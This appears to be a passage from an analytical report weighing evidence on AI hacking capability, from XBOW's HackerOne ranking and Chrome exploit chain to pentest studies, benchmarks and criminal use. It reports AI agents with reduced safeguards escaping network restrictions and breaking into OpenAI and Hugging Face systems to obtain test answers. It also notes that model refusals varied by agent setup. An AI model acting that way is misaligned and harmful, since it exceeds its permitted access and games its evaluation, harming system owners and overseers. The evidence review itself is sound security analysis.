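In July 2025, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic covered the ranking in issue 420 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "AI pentesting systems out-compete humans". He repeated XBOW's statement that its system needs no human input. He was more careful in his own conclusion, calling the result a sign that useful AI pentesters could already compete with "economically incentivized humans". He thought AI attackers and defenders might change the balance between offence and defence over the coming years.

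The word "incentivized" is a problem here because at least 35% of XBOW's accepted reports went to programmes that pay nothing, where other hackers had no financial reason to look. XBOW also spent more running the system than it earned in bounties. The ranking shows that XBOW could compete for reputation, but is weak evidence that it could do so for money.

In an online discussion of Clark's article, one sceptic treated the announcement as a clear example of exaggerated AI publicity. The sceptic cited the objection about upvotes, which was mistaken, and the one about unpaid programmes, which was overstated. Even if both had been right, they would have shown only that the ranking was poor evidence of skill, and organisations would still have accepted 433 of XBOW's reports.

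In October 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier, with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, used the ranking to support a much broader warning in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Their one sentence about XBOW credited it with over 1,000 "new vulnerabilities", but that was the number of reports it had submitted. A fifth of the reports were duplicates, and organisations had accepted fewer than half. The essay's other examples included criminals' use of Anthropic's Claude models in real attacks and a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing.

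The paper's case that AI can attack computer systems would be almost as strong without XBOW. But the paper also claims that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers". Its only example comparing machines with people is XBOW's ranking, which can't support a claim that strong.

XBOW cited the ranking to dispute the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, Ziegler (2026) replied that XBOW's agents did this every day, and gave the global first place as part of his evidence. But an unpaid report earns 7 points on HackerOne whether the attack took one step or 50, so the ranking doesn't show that the agents can carry out long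 attacks. Ziegler's better evidence was a 48-step attack that started from a low-severity flaw and ended with the system reconstructing a file from the target's server. He also conceded that the experts were writing about complete intrusions, whereas XBOW does penetration tests within an agreed scope.

### Easy flaws, found cheaply

The experts who spoke to CyberScoop in 2025 had a more specific doubt, that XBOW might be good only at finding the easier kinds of flaw. Prins said such tools did not yet excel in business impact, referring to business logic flaws. He thought an AI would struggle to find these because it would have to understand the application's purpose and how the business around it operates.

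Koran based her remark about "surface material" on XBOW's badges, which were for data leaks, exposed XML files, cross-site scripting, command injection and faulty access control. She contrasted these with "more in-depth campaigns". But command injection can be disastrous, however easy the flaw was to find, because it lets an attacker run commands on the target's server.

Ellis separated difficulty from damage more clearly, saying that the easily confirmed flaws that tools like XBOW find "vary pretty wildly in impact". He thought language models do well on these flaws because they are good at working with firm instructions and clear feedback. This fits XBOW's design, since its validators provide that kind of feedback.

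De Moor denied that XBOW's finds were shallow. The GlobalProtect case gives his view some support, because the system had to be persistent to find that flaw, but the flaw was not serious.

An attacker may not need to find anything harder than predictable errors. Ellis pointed out that the internet is full of them, which suits a system that can run day and night. Schneier and his co-authors argued that AI doesn't have to beat people at a task to be useful, as long as it is better in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

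*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the economic version of this argument. Skilled labour is scarce, so attackers have had to save tailored attacks for valuable targets and use generic ones on everybody else. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets and make a profit even if few succeeded. If, for example, an attempt costs $20 and one in 200 works, each success costs $4,000, which is worth paying for a criminal who expects a $10,000 ransom.

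XBOW's finances don't show whether AI attacks were already profitable in 2025. The system ran at a loss, but a criminal could often extort much more with a flaw than the bounty for reporting it.

### From websites to other software

XBOW earned its ranking on web applications. Attacking a browser or an operating system takes different skills, so the ranking alone gave little reason to expect XBOW to succeed at either.

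Better evidence came in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic reported that Claude had written a working attack on a browser flaw, but only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences. Claude could not yet write a "full chain", which combines several flaws to get past all those defences. In June, Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* described a test on 41 flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Mythos model, with occasional human hints, reached the highest level on 21 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two.

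In August 2026, XBOW completed a full Chrome chain, combining three previously unknown flaws so that a Windows user only had to load a web page for an attacker's program to run outside the browser's protective barriers. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), from the news site The Hacker News, reports that the work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, using OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a Chrome attack.

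This was much harder than the typical HackerOne report, and it answers some of Koran's criticism. The work was also less autonomous. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the attack. According to The Hacker News, people at XBOW picked the targets, gave the agents background information, questioned their findings and decided how to combine the parts. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) explained in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that XBOW had divided the work into parallel campaigns with narrow goals instead of asking one agent to do everything. Dolan-Gavitt, who had taught offensive security at university, built the winning chain with the agents himself.

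The six days also followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. By the August sprint, the company had backup parts ready, which it needed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models existed, a team of four would have taken six to nine months. Even if that estimate is generous to his employer, the time saved is very large.

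Another team's experience suggests that six days was unusually quick. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome exploit chain that combined five flaws and earned $117,000. It took three months of part-time work in 2026, much of it done by AI.

In a press release published in Chinese as 蕃新聞's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), de Moor concluded from XBOW's chain that attackers were already moving with the same speed and ease. The chain shows only that an expert with a public model, $40,000 and a prepared company behind him could do it. Few criminals have all of those, though a well-funded intelligence agency might.

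### From a flaw to an intrusion

After getting in, an intruder usually has to reach other machines, keep access to them, evade defenders and take something of value. HackerOne gives no points for most of this, and many programmes forbid it.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They compared up to ten hours of work from each and scored every flaw for technical difficulty and severity. One version of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals.

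This is better evidence than the leaderboard that an AI can match good pentesters, because everyone had to test the same network and couldn't pick an easier one. But ten people are too few for firm statistics, and the researchers were testing their own agent. They also reported that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59. The $18 version beat only half of the professionals, and 55% of its findings were valid.

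The study is less favourable to AI on intrusion. When the best professionals found a flaw, they were more likely to use it to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. In one case it reported minor problems with a remote-control tool but missed a flaw in the same tool that let an attacker run commands on Windows machines. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw, but ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface. The network's defenders also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked.

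*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found a similar weakness. It tested AI agents in simulated networks and web applications, and they did much better when told which web addresses were vulnerable. GPT-5.5 carried out complex attacks but did not completely take over one of the networks. The agents also found some previously unknown flaws in popular applications.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in late November 2026, reports results on 100 private web exercises in which the agent gets no source code or hints. Each exercise has four stages, from the first break to the completed attack. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, completed 178 of the 400 stages but only 22 of the 100 exercises. BB Arena publishes no human scores for comparison. It sells exercises for training AI models, so it has some interest in keeping the exercises hard. The ranking excludes 11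 of the 31 configurations tested because they refused too many exercises on safety grounds, so the best score may understate what current models could do.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind XBOW's Chrome chain, completed only 12 of these exercises. It had no expert to direct it and cost about $2 per exercise, while the Chrome chain cost $40,000. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but a model's score when it works alone on a small budget is a poor guide to what an expert can do with it.

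By then AI agents had also carried out real intrusions that no one intended. In the best-known case, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards and trying to find the solutions to a test. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), they used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

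In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) attributed the Hugging Face break-in to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was reporting on a congressional hearing in December about a series of such hacks by several companies' models. One witness, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue", because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. That affects who is to blame, but the agents still got into systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are much stronger evidence that AI models can break into systems than anything XBOW did on HackerOne.

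### From authorised testing to crime

XBOW's product has controls that a criminal would remove. Ziegler wrote that the product checks each action before carrying it out, stays within the permitted targets and doesn't run anything it can't confirm is safe. A criminal also doesn't need a staff review or a polished report, and can ignore false positives that would lose a bounty hunter points.

The main obstacle for criminals is that many commercial models refuse to help. Lin and colleagues found that whether a model refuses depends heavily on how it is set up. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, refused the task outright, but ARTEMIS met no refusals when it used the same underlying model. Developers have even less control over models with open weights, which anyone can download and run privately. One of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed 21 of BB Arena's exercises at $1.59 per success,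 while the leader completed 22 at about $42 per success. In August, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models of this sort.

Recorded cases already show that criminals use AI, so XBOW's ranking isn't needed to establish it. Schneier and his co-authors described one that Anthropic reported in August 2025, two months after XBOW's announcement. The attacker used Claude to break into networks, collect passwords, choose which data to steal, set the ransom demands and write the extortion messages. Ziegler cited another intrusion, from November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made only the critical decisions.

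In written testimony in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft. It said unskilled criminals were benefiting too. Witnesses at a June hearing also described the first case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, according to *AI Cyber Risks, China Concerns Dominate US Hearing* (2026).

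These cases support Clark's concern about offence and defence better than the ranking does, but they don't show that the AI was more skilled than a human expert. In several of them, the AI seems to have been valuable mainly because it saved labour.

### What people still do better

HackerOne was still making Prins's point about business logic more than a year later. In an interview for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague said AI was good at finding familiar flaws at scale but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process open to abuse. Asked how long people would keep this advantage, she wouldn't give a date.

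HackerOne makes its money from organisations that want outside researchers to test their systems, so Sprague has a commercial reason to say that people remain necessary. Sprague argued in an earlier article, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), that bounties would be falling if AI were pushing researchers aside. Instead, researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier.

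That argument is weak, because the researchers use AI as well. Higher payments show that organisations still want the flaws found, but they don't show how much of that work people did. A survey that Sprague cited has the same problem. In it, 72% of researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, which could mean that people are moving to work AI can't do, or that AI is helping them find these flaws.

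Her remarks about easy flaws are more convincing because they go against HackerOne's interest. She wrote that AI had "automated the floor" of bug hunting and expected routine findings to earn less. Ellis made a similar prediction in 2025, saying that systems like XBOW would compete with people mainly at discovery, which "isn't the hard part". Repair now lags behind discovery. Sprague reported that organisations had cut the time taken to fix critical flaws by roughly 70% in a year, but the backlog of unfixed ones had still grown because discovery had sped up even more.
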